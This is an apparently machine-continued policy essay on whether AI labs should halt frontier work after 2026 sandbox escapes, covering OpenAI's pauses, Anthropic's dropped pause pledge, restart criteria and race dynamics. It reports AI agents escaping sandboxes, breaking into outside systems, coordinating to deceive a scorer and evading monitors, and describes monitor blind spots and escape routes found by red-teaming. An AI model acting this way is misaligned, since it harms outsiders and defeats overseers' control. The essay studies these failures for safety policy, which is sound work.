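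Regulators in other industries have generally not let companies go ahead just because nobody can prove a new kind of machine safe before building it. An AI lab might make the same argument and call a demand for proof unfair. But when a reactor goes outside the conditions its safety analysis covers, the operator has to correct the problem or shut it down. The lack of a method for proving an AI system safe is therefore a better reason to stop work than to continue.

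Finally, no American agency licenses the training or testing of frontier models, so nobody can suspend a licence as the CDC suspended Fort Detrick's registration. The government can still stop an AI company's work. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to shut down its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security, according to The Next Web (2026). A reported jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, prompted the order, and Anthropic called the order disproportionate. But officials have no published standard that sets out in advance what will trigger an order and what a lab must show to have it lifted. A lab can write such a standard for itself without waiting for a licensing body, and the geneticists of 1974 did not wait for one either.

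None of these differences gives a lab a reason to continue an experiment it cannot contain. If anything, a machine that may look for ways out, and whose abilities are uncertain, calls for more caution than a pump does. But the differences do undermine Huang's confidence in the repair, because a lab may not know when it has fixed its sandbox, whereas a team in his industry usually knows when it has fixed a fault.

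### Whether a halt would end the safety work too

Someone who accepts all of this may still think a halt would be a mistake, because researchers learn how to contain AI by experiment. OpenAI found the flaws in its July sandbox because agents exploited them. Its monitors are better now because its engineers had real misbehaviour to study, and Anthropic could test its new monitors only by replaying its own incidents. A weaker model would probably not have found the same flaws. On this view, a halt would not reduce the risk. If labs stopped testing their most capable models, they would know no more about containing them a year later, and they would stop producing evidence of danger that could inform the public and might persuade governments to act.

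This serious objection succeeds against a halt to everything, because a company that switched off all its models and sent its researchers home would learn very little. Huang has a version of the objection in mind when he asks for more computing power for evaluation.

The comparison with engineering is a much weaker argument against halting only the experiments that a lab cannot contain. Researchers need an agent that tries to escape, but they don't need to expose the public to it. Carmakers likewise learned a great deal about crashes by driving cars into walls on private land.

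The US government also set a precedent for stopping dangerous work while sparing the part that protects people. In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, it paused funding for gain-of-function research on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. Scientists complained that this would delay vaccines and disease surveillance. The pause initially stopped 21 projects, but the National Institutes of Health could make exceptions and eventually let 10 continue. The pause lasted until December 2017.

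Exceptions to a halt would be harder to limit in AI than in engineering. A lab can describe almost any experiment as safety research, and much of what makes a model safer, such as following instructions more reliably, also makes it more useful. If the lab grants its own exceptions, the halt may cover very little.

### What researchers can learn from smaller models

Some safety research does not need frontier models as its subjects. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), an August study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, is the best recent evidence. AI agents acted as the researchers and tried to train small open models, whose parameters anyone can download, out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents proposed training methods and data, and tried to improve several safety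 scores at once without making the models much less capable.

The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, in longer conversations designed to draw out bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had worked on. Twenty-eight experienced human researchers had up to eight hours each to devise a method, and their methods did worse. Giving the agents the humans' ideas as a starting point did not help.

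The comparison with humans is less impressive than it sounds, because a one-shot method from a single day's work is easy to beat. The transfer of the methods to larger models is the result that matters for a halt. If a lab can find a remedy on a small model and apply it to a larger one, it can do a good deal of alignment research while its riskiest tests are suspended.

It is uncertain how far the improvements reported in Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* would apply to frontier models. A model 4.7 times larger than a small one may still be far from the frontier. Anthropic acknowledges that it has yet to study production-grade models and that its tests are only proxies for real-world misbehaviour. It also did not check whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. This could be the biggest gap, because labs use reinforcement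 learning to make agents more capable, and an agent rewarded for results may learn to cheat again.

The study also deals with failures that researchers already know how to measure, but no public benchmark in July 2026 covered hundreds of agents organising themselves through a message board to deceive a scorer. The agents in the study were trying to make models behave better, not to build a sandbox that could contain a badly behaved one. Better behaviour makes escapes less likely, but the study did not measure escapes.

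The study is awkward evidence for a broad halt because, although its subjects were small, its researchers were AI agents working with software tools. Anthropic's *automated alignment researchers* describes an earlier experiment that used the company's own model, Claude, in the same role. Nine copies worked on how to train a model without correct answers so that it does nearly as well as a model trained with them. After 800 hours of combined research, they had closed 97 per cent of the gap, for about $18,000. A lab that suspended all tool use by its best models would lose this cheap help, unless weaker agents could do the job or the lab could contain these agents well enough to make an exception.

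*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that relying on such agents could go wrong even if they do not sabotage the work. Much alignment research consists of tasks with no clear right answer, which are hard to supervise. The results could therefore contain systematic errors that neither humans nor agents notice, leaving a lab confident in an unsafe model. The August study largely avoids this problem because it covers only failures with agreed tests. No such test exists for whether a sandbox will contain next year's model, so a lab should not rely solely on an automated researcher's judgement about it. The essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* is more hopeful, because automated researchers could do a huge amount of work on methods for checking AI, but it also treats evaluation as a central difficulty.

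### Isolation, consent and a pause in capability

A lab that needs to study its newest model can do so under stronger containment, most simply on machines with no outside connection. For research on containment itself, the lab could put one sandbox inside another. An agent that got out of the inner one would arrive in a closed network with dummy websites and servers, where researchers could watch what it did next without exposing anyone outside the lab to it. Apart from expense, the main drawback is reduced realism, since the model may recognise the dummies.

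Some tests need real targets, and a lab can ask those targets for permission. Companies already hire security firms to break into their systems under contract. A lab could make similar agreements with organisations willing to let its agents attack a live system at an agreed time, with staff standing by. Hugging Face would have had much less reason to object if it had agreed to the experiment. Such an agreement covers only the organisation that signs it, so the lab would still have to keep its agents out of everyone else's systems.

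Researchers can also make the model itself less dangerous during a test. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes a method that confines knowledge with dangerous uses to separate modules of a model, which its developer can switch off. If the method works on the largest models, a lab could study how an agent cooperates or cheats while its hacking skills are switched off. This would not help with hacking evaluations, which measure those skills.

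Or a lab could stop making its models more capable for a while and keep testing the ones it has. This answers the objection about lost knowledge most directly. Safety researchers now work on models that their colleagues will replace within months, and a pause would let them finish studying one before starting the next. They could test whether a repaired sandbox holds against the same model over thousands of runs, which no lab can learn while the model keeps changing. But a pause would not make the existing models safe to test. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July escaped during an evaluation, and evaluations would continue during a pause, so the lab would also need better isolation.

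A lab cannot learn how its newest agents behave among real people on the live web from tests with a small model, a closed network or a few volunteers. If it cannot keep the risk to outsiders low enough, it will have to wait for that knowledge, and it should not release the model for that use in the meantime. The delay hurts the lab and its customers first, but if the lab goes ahead anyway, a failure may harm people who had no say in the experiment.

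## What stopping can cover, and what the labs have halted

A lab that accepts that it must wait still has to decide what to switch off. Its options run roughly from narrow to wide:

- one run
- one class of tests, such as hacking evaluations
- the training of one model
- all work in which its strongest models use tools
- the release of products
- all frontier development

The order is only rough, because a lab can stop releasing products while its tests carry on, or the reverse.

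### What each stop would have prevented in 2026

Ending a single run helps only if somebody notices the trouble in time. Stopping promptly after the alert on 20 September would have cut off OpenAI's model more than two hours sooner. Nobody noticed the run that broke into Australia's Medicare portal until OpenAI searched its old records weeks later.

A halt to hacking tests would have prevented the most harm for the amount of work given up. If OpenAI had kept those tests suspended after its server crashed on 4 July, the breach of Hugging Face would almost certainly not have happened. Anthropic and Google could have avoided most of their break-ins the same way, though they had less warning. But the halt would not have covered the agent in the Medicare portal, which was researching medical spending, or the model that got out in September, which was trying to identify a blogger. A lab that defines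 its riskiest tests by subject will miss runs like these, so it would do better to define them by what the model can reach.

Stopping the training of one model might also have prevented the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI began training several research models in May and June, and one of them later drove most of the attack. Agents in that round of training first got onto the internet on 26 May. If OpenAI had stopped the round then, the model might never have reached the July tests. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, would still have been running, and OpenAI reports that its agents copied private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

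All the escapes involved tool use. If OpenAI had halted all tool-using work by its strongest models in late May, the halt would have covered every later escape by its agents described above, provided that those models made all of them. It would also have stopped much harmless work, including safety research by AI agents.

A halt to releases would not have prevented any of these containment failures, because they all happened in training or testing. Such a halt protects customers and the people customers might attack.

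The effect of halting all frontier development depends on whether the halt includes tests. If the labs had stopped only the training of new models on 1 July, OpenAI would still have had the model that attacked Hugging Face and could have tested it. A halt that also covered tests would have prevented every later escape, but it would also have stopped most work on containing the next model.

Even a wide halt inside a company can miss tests that outsiders run. In July the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute was testing GPT-5.6 Sol on a practice network when the model began using real accounts and services outside it. The institute noticed on 28 July, according to OpenAI, and found no sign that the activity had affected anyone. By then OpenAI had restricted similar work on its own computers. In August it promised to recommend security controls to its outside testers.

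### What OpenAI halted, and why it started again

OpenAI's stops in 2026 were all partial, and several overlapped.

| What OpenAI stopped | When | Grounds for resuming |
|---|---|---|
| Its own staff's use of one unreleased model | Before the July breach became public | Tests of new safeguards |
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet | From about 20 July; some still paused on 26 August | A review of each kind of work |
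| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks from late July | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements |
| Work on its Astra model that fell short of new security controls | From 7 August | A move to more secure systems |
| All tool-using work by its most capable models | From after 20 September to 23 October at the latest | Offline training and simulated attacks |

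In the earliest of these stops, which drew little attention, OpenAI withdrew a model from internal use after problems emerged, built new safeguards and then restored limited access. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, the blogger thezvi praised the company for pausing and for describing the episode in detail, but objected that better controls would not change the model's willingness to get around its instructions to finish a task. A lab can reasonably resume work with such a model, but only if the controls are good enough.

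Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, calls the summer halt the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of AI development over safety. That is right if the earlier episode counts as a pause in use rather than development. The summer halt was much narrower than the headline suggests, since smaller training runs, other research and product work continued.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company lifted the restrictions. It restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly, then decided separately whether each kind of work could resume. Safety and alignment research got priority access to the more secure systems. This is a sensible answer to the worry that a halt would end safety work, although OpenAI alone decided what counted as safety work. The new monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to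 the cost of running the models it covered.

The hold on the largest run is the most informative, because OpenAI had said what it wanted to learn first. It planned to use smaller runs to study the model's behaviour, check the safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. On 19 August, eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) suggested watching whether OpenAI would disclose specific conditions for resuming, since these would show whether the pause had measurable tests. The run was still on hold a week later, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the company had restarted it on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place.

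OpenAI did publish some evidence about behaviour. It gave its models very hard hacking tasks in a simulation that offered tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. But the restarted run was meant to produce future versions of Astra, and further reinforcement learning can change how a model behaves. The results were therefore better evidence about the model at the start of the run than about the models it would produce.

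A lab can also have requirements in place without showing that they work. Twenty-three days after the restart, another research model reached the internet from a sandbox.

### The wider pause in September

OpenAI announced its next pause on 25 September, but accounts differ on how much it covered. Zinner says OpenAI stopped training, evaluating or otherwise running its most capable models with tools. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, quotes OpenAI's Micah Carroll as saying that "all inference" for these models had stopped. Inference means running a trained model, with or without tools, so Carroll's version is broader.

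Either version covers much more than the faulty run. That makes sense because the company did not know how far the problem extended, and a lab that cannot yet tell which runs share a fault has to stop all those that might. Kahn reports that Transluce, an independent research group, had found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September.

OpenAI also abandoned the model that had escaped and decided to start a new training run. In July it had quarantined the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the research model behind the Hugging Face attack. These stops applied to particular models, and resuming other work did not bring those models back.

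On 23 October OpenAI said it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. The pause had lasted at most 33 days. OpenAI had better grounds for resuming this time, because it had moved training into offline environments and so removed a means of escape that it had previously tried to control. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reports that frontier models would no longer have any internet access during training.

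OpenAI also did a great deal of red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weak points. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company used its strongest models as the attackers. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that OpenAI had meant to isolate. It was much better to find these weaknesses during a halt than afterwards, and they suggest that restarting soon after 20 September, with only the known gap closed, would have been a mistake.

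### Anthropic's delay and the staff who want more

Anthropic stopped work at a different point. Amodei confirmed in his essay of 30 November that the company had recently delayed pre-training its next model by six weeks and pushed back its release schedule for frontier models.

Neither measure would have prevented Anthropic's break-ins, which came from tests of models it already had. The delay helps mainly by giving researchers more time to prepare for a more capable model. VandeHei and Allen report its length but no test that Anthropic had to pass before starting. If the company simply chose six weeks, the delay would end on schedule whether or not the researchers were ready.

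Employees who think their companies' strongest models are unsafe to release, or who want to stop training new ones, would go further. Axios reporter Madison Mills described their views shortly before Thanksgiving, and Amodei's essay confirmed part of her report, including the delays. But the words "many" and "some" leave it unclear how common these views are.

The two views call for stopping different things. Staff still test a model and use it for research inside the company when the lab is afraid to release it. The containment failures of 2026 all began in that kind of work, so withholding a model does not address this danger. Stopping new training at least keeps the danger from growing, but the lab would still have to contain the models that already worry its staff.

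### The promise to "halt further development"

OpenAI had committed in advance to stopping in one situation. Its *Preparedness Framework*, which it first published in 2023 and updated in April 2025, sets levels for dangerous capabilities. If a model reached the highest level, Critical, OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security standards fit for that level.

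For hacking, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking well-defended targets when somebody gives it only a high-level goal.

Within days of OpenAI's admission in July, several critics argued that its models had already reached this level (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*). Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI, said it looked "awfully like" a Critical model. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the threshold supported this, since the model had worked independently over a weekend, trying different attacks and combining several unknown flaws. Peter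 Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this did not meet the threshold, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

Johnson also saw how OpenAI might disagree. "All severity levels" could mean that a model has to find the gravest kind of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system. The agents also broke into only a handful of systems, which may not count as "many", and it is debatable how well defended those were. Finally, the definition refers to a model, whereas about 700 agents pooled their discoveries in July, and one agent alone might have fallen short. But a lab can easily run 700 copies of a model, so a threshold that excludes what they can do together would be a poor measure of danger.

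The critics have a better argument under the second condition. Nobody had given the agents even the high-level goal of attacking Hugging Face, but they still devised a strategy and carried it out.

OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about the threshold, and Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* got no response either. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) states that the company had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the lower level, High. On 1 September, OpenAI called Astra the first model it was designating Critical. This implies that the July models had not qualified, but neither post explains how OpenAI applied the definition to the attack. A Critical label would have made little difference to the research model, which OpenAI had already quarantined, but it would have mattered more for Sol, which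 customers were using.

A similar dispute had arisen in February over GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had rated High for hacking. Safety experts said the company had skipped safeguards its policy required for such a model. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods. Johnson pointed out in July that the agents behind the Hugging Face attack could clearly work that way.

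Astra was a clearer test of the promise. On 7 August OpenAI could not rule out that the model was Critical, so it paused the Astra work that did not meet its new security controls. Inquirer reports that much of the work on Astra was still suspended later that month, but some training and testing continued. On 1 September OpenAI declared Astra Critical and said in the same post that its safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model two days later (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

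OpenAI never halted all development of its first Critical model. Whether it broke its promise depends on how strictly one reads the word "specified" in its framework. On a lenient reading, work could continue because OpenAI had described its new controls by 7 August. The framework also requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks of a Critical model during development, and OpenAI can say that it paused any work that did not yet have them. Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, thought the August slowdown broadly fitted the framework.

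The larger weakness is that the halt depends on how the developer labels its own model. OpenAI may have needed until September to finish its evaluations. But a company that wanted to avoid a halt could keep investigating until its safeguards were ready, and only then announce that its model had crossed the threshold. A better promise would take effect as soon as the company could no longer rule out the Critical level.

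Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching its Critical thresholds. OpenAI has good reason to add rules for training and testing, but it can redraft the framework alone as models near the limits, which a reactor's owner cannot do with an operating licence. Nolan notes that European law requires frontier labs to adopt such a safety policy, though the framework itself is a voluntary commitment. OpenAI (2026) likewise says the framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. If the new version drops the promise to halt, regulators may have little power to object.

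### Who decides on a restart

By its own accounts, OpenAI itself made each decision to restart. In late September, its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a stricter internal process, in which a lab would have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability makes AI harder to analyse.

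卜 describes OpenAI's review process in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. After a team writes its safety case, someone outside the team looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent, to which the team has to reply. Senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The company's Safety and Security Committee can see the documents, and auditors should get enough access to check them. OpenAI was still introducing these measures when it published them.

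The individual veto is an improvement, because one unconvinced reviewer can stop a run. The written dissent should help too, since it assigns someone to find fault. But everyone with a veto works for the company, which loses money while the run is idle. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, pointed out in August that outsiders find it hard to tell whether a lab is sincere about a pause. They would find it equally hard to tell whether a reviewer felt free to use the veto.

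Embedded assessors could help with this. They are outsiders who work inside a lab with much of an employee's access, so they can examine the evidence before a restart. In September OpenAI said it would let outside organisations assess its models during training and development. Huang also welcomes third-party auditors, but Zinner observes that it is still unsettled whether these auditors would see the evidence before the lab decides.

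Such access proved valuable in the investigation of the Hugging Face breach. METR (2026) thanked OpenAI for its willingness to share broader datasets, which had greatly strengthened the report. But a company that grants access voluntarily can reduce it when the findings become awkward. An assessor also needs the right to publish an objection before the restart, because otherwise the lab can hear the objection in private and resume work anyway.

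Even then, an assessor can only embarrass the lab, while a public authority could forbid the restart. Amodei has suggested giving the American government power to block training and releases. Such an authority would need people who understand the evidence, and it might be slow. The FAA took 20 months to clear the Boeing 737 MAX to fly again, while OpenAI's September pause lasted about a month.

These arrangements can be combined, with stronger outside checks for more serious failures. A developer could restart after a lapse whose cause it understands if it publishes what it changed. If the failure recurs, embedded assessors should publish their opinion before work restarts, because the developer has already been wrong about its own repair. If an escape could do serious harm on a large scale, a public authority should decide by a deadline whether work restarts, using the assessors' evidence.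 Until such an authority exists, a lab could agree by contract not to restart without its assessors' consent.

### What a restart should have to show

After the September escape, OpenAI said it would resume once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had done more red-teaming. The first condition covers only the gap the company already knew about. The second doesn't require any particular result, so a lab could meet it even if the attackers kept getting out.

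OpenAI's safety case for the September run suggests better criteria for a restart. It assumed that the sandbox would hold and that monitoring would catch any escape. Before restarting, the lab should have to test both assumptions, and say in advance what result would count as a pass.

To test the first assumption, the lab could run the model many times inside a second, closed network and count the escapes from the inner sandbox. In the invented example of a lab testing its newest model, the lab met its limit if the chance of escape was at most 1 in 5,000 per run. If the true chance is p, the probability of no escapes in N independent runs is (1 − p)^N. If p is 1 in 5,000, this falls to 5 per cent after about 15,000 runs. So 15,000 runs without an escape would let the lab say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the chance was below 1 in 5,000.

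That is a lot of testing, but Anthropic's first search for past escapes covered more than 141,000 test runs. If a model escaped and the lab fixed the hole, the count would have to restart, because the earlier runs tested a different sandbox. The calculation also holds only if the test runs resemble the real ones. A model might behave better if it recognised the test, so the lab should tell the model to escape in some runs and give it plenty of time.

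The second assumption needs its own test, because a monitor can miss escapes that the sandbox fails to prevent. The lab could stage escapes without warning the people on duty and publish how many the monitor missed. Some of the staged escapes should gain the model nothing useful, because OpenAI's monitor had underrated successful connections of that kind. The lab should also test the monitor in the same environment as the real run, because a test elsewhere would not have revealed that OpenAI had set a detector to ignore the September sandbox.

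A restart also depends on a third assumption, that somebody or something will stop the run after an alert. The public summary of the safety case leaves this out, but OpenAI has since addressed it. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the company announced on 18 November that research work would stop automatically if monitoring found that a model had reached the internet, and that a model's output would stop within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

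The 35 seconds are counted from the order to stop, but the long delay in September came before anyone had decided to stop the run. A drill should therefore measure the whole time from the escape to the end of the run, and should include a case in which the automatic stop fails and a tired employee has to decide at night whether to stop the run.

A lab should also show why it expects the next model to behave better, but restarting should not depend on this, because training that penalised escapes did not prevent the one in September. It is safer to assume that the next model will try to escape, and to require a sandbox, monitor and stop that work when it does.

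Finally, safety evidence should expire when the system or its setting changes, and the lab should have to repeat the tests. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy "in a given context". A more capable model, a new tool or a connection to the live web changes that context. OpenAI's guidelines partly cover this by calling for a plan to pause all affected training when a new discovery, such as a security flaw, could invalidate a safety case. A lab should write down these triggers before it restarts because, as Brianna Rosen of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy said of the August slowdown, an effective strategy for pacing "cannot be improvised during a crisis".

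## The objection that rivals would carry on

A lab can write down in advance what would trigger a stop and still refuse to stop because its rivals would carry on. This is the labs' main defence for continuing. They can accept that an uncontained experiment endangers outsiders and still argue that stopping alone would remove only one developer's risk and give the lead to others who may be less careful, which could leave the public in more danger.

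### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic has set out this reasoning most fully, since it once promised to stop. Its first policy, published in September 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped the promise on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which the risk to society depends on every developer. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and more careful companies could no longer study safety. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet.

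One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Anthropic's old promise was less firm than many people thought. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended the exception to any rival about to reach one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Still, thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders believe Anthropic broke its word, and that some now consider the labs' safety commitments worthless. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, accepts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic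 was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

Karnofsky also favored dropping the promise because it gave Anthropic a motive to conclude that its models were not dangerous, since finding them dangerous would have forced a pause. He felt that pressure himself, though he does not think it led to any unreasonable decisions.

He also expects some companies just behind the frontier to see a rival's pause as "an opportunity rather than a warning". He therefore rejects the prisoner's dilemma comparison that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) made in July. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would rather stop together than race each other, so an enforceable agreement would help them both. A company that would rather race than see everyone stop has no reason to sign such an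 agreement.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy still promises delay in two cases, both of which depend on competitors. The promises cover "highly capable" models, meaning those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic cannot. Neither promise is likely to apply in a close race, because the first requires a clear lead and the second lapses if even one competitor with such a model cannot make the argument.

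The escapes of 2026 did not change Amodei's mind about stopping. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, he argues, authoritarian states must not build it first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This condition is close to Huang's for closing a lab, and a repeated containment failure would not meet it.

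The American government has made the same argument about China. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying "We can't pause" because "the Chinese won't pause".

### How close the rivals are

A lab that stops work loses its lead only if a rival is close enough to take it, and among the American labs there are rivals that close. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wrote in mid-September that Anthropic was winning the race, two weeks after OpenAI's release of Astra had prompted talk of a "generational leap". As of early December, the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and any of the three could lose its place in a few weeks.

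The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind. The real gap may be wider, since OpenAI, for one, has had stronger models than those it sells. According to Olson (2026) in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, Chinese startups made most of the best open models, and some American companies already use them to save money. Customers can also switch quickly. According to 董, Huang told Klein that open models' share of use had risen from about 20 per cent at the start of the year to about 70 per cent. That figure measures popularity rather than ability, and Huang's company owns the main site for distributing such models.

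How much a lab loses by stopping therefore depends on how long it stops. A lab that halted for a month could lose its place among the American leaders, but a developer several months behind would not overtake it in that time. Bessent's warning applies much more to a long halt of all frontier development than to a few weeks without hacking tests. OpenAI stayed in the leading group despite its partial pauses in the summer and autumn.

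### What a stop does to the risk today

Suppose a lab's experiments carry a chance *h* of serious harm to outsiders each month. If the lab stops them, a share *d* of the work moves to rivals, whose work is *r* times as risky. The rivals' added work carries a risk of *h* × *d* × *r*, so the total risk to the public falls by *h*(1 − *dr*). Stopping therefore reduces the total risk whenever *dr* is below 1.

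With invented figures of *h* = 1 per cent, *d* = 0.4 and *r* = 1.5, the rivals' extra work adds 0.6 percentage points of risk, and the total falls by 0.4 points a month. Other invented values show how the answer can change:

| Share of the work that moves to rivals (*d*) | Riskiness of rivals' work (*r*) | Change in total risk per month, if *h* is 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 | Falls by 0.85 points |
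| 0.4 | 1.5 | Falls by 0.4 points |
| 0.4 | 3 | Rises by 0.2 points |
| 0.9 | 1.5 | Rises by 0.35 points |

The share *d* includes only the work that rivals take on because the lab stopped, not work they would have done anyway. For a hacking evaluation, *d* is probably close to zero. If OpenAI stops testing a research model, Google cannot test that model and has no reason to run more tests of its own. *d* grows when a stop is wide enough to delay products, because customers and investors then take their money to rivals, who can spend it on more computing and experiments.

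The objection is therefore weak against the halt proposed in step 3 of the argument, which covers only experiments that the lab cannot contain. Anthropic and Amodei mostly raise it against a halt to all frontier development, where it is much stronger.

The labs also tend to assume that *r* is above 1. Every lab can believe that its rivals are more dangerous than it is, but they cannot all be right. In 2026 OpenAI had a clear recurring failure, while Google and Anthropic disclosed lapses over the summer. If OpenAI's work had moved to those two after 20 September, *r* might have been below 1, in which case stopping would have reduced the total risk even if all the work had moved. But a lab that searches its records and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that does neither, so a rival with a clean record may still be more dangerous.

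### What it does to the race

The calculation leaves out later effects. If a stop changes which company first builds a much more powerful AI, the added risk is the change in a given rival's chance of being first, multiplied by how much more dangerous its lead would be.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a lab maintains a wide halt for six months. At 0.4 points a month, the halt spares outsiders 2.4 points of risk. It also makes a less careful rival 5 percentage points more likely to lead. The chance of a catastrophe is 12 per cent if that rival leads and 10 per cent if the lab does. The halt therefore adds 5 per cent of 2 points, or 0.1 points, of risk.

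The two figures measure different harms, so subtracting 0.1 from 2.4 does not show that the halt is a success. The 2.4 might refer to harms like a hospital network losing its computers for a week, and the 0.1 to a catastrophe that kills millions. If the catastrophe is more than 24 times as bad as the hospital's trouble, the halt does more harm than good, and the catastrophe is surely far worse than that.

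But weighting the harms by their size would absurdly let almost any lab justify almost any harm to outsiders by claiming a tiny effect on who wins the race. The evidence for the two figures is also very unequal, because a lab can count escapes but nobody can measure a 5-point shift in who will lead or a 2-point difference between two companies' chances of causing a catastrophe. The lab making these guesses also profits from the answer. A decision-maker should therefore consider the two effects separately, and give the later one more weight the longer and wider the halt is.

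Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled the later effect in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The probability that its AI avoids disaster equals the safety level the team chose. The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a team minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 values a rival's safe success as much as its own, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

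When the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Call the lead Δ, the enmity *e* and the leader's safety level *s*. The second team can win by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which gives it a chance of roughly *s* − Δ of winning safely. Staying behind is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to it. It therefore prefers to cut its safety once *s* is above Δ/*e*, so the leader goes no higher than that. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40 per cent. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent.

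This partly supports the labs' objection. If a careful leader stops for a while and then rejoins the race, its lead is smaller, and every team near the front is under more pressure to skimp on safety. But if the leader leaves for good, the second team takes over, and its safety level depends on its own lead over the third, which may be larger or smaller than the former leader's. So the model does not imply that a stop always makes disaster more likely.

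In the paper's model, more teams and more enmity can also increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. Surprisingly, the danger also grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. This result is awkward for Anthropic, which has promised to publish comparisons with competitors if it relies on their conduct to justify going ahead. Publishing how good each lab's safeguards are might have a different effect, but the model does not cover that.

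In the model, all the danger comes from the finished AI, and tests harm nobody. No team learns from a pause or persuades anyone by pausing. The model is therefore a good explanation of why the labs want to slow down together, but it has little bearing on whether one of them may run a hacking test in a leaky sandbox.

### "If we don't, someone else will"

Even if a lab is right that rivals would carry on without it, it may not be entitled to use that as a reason to continue. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975), including that of a scientist who accepts weapons work because somebody else would otherwise take the job.

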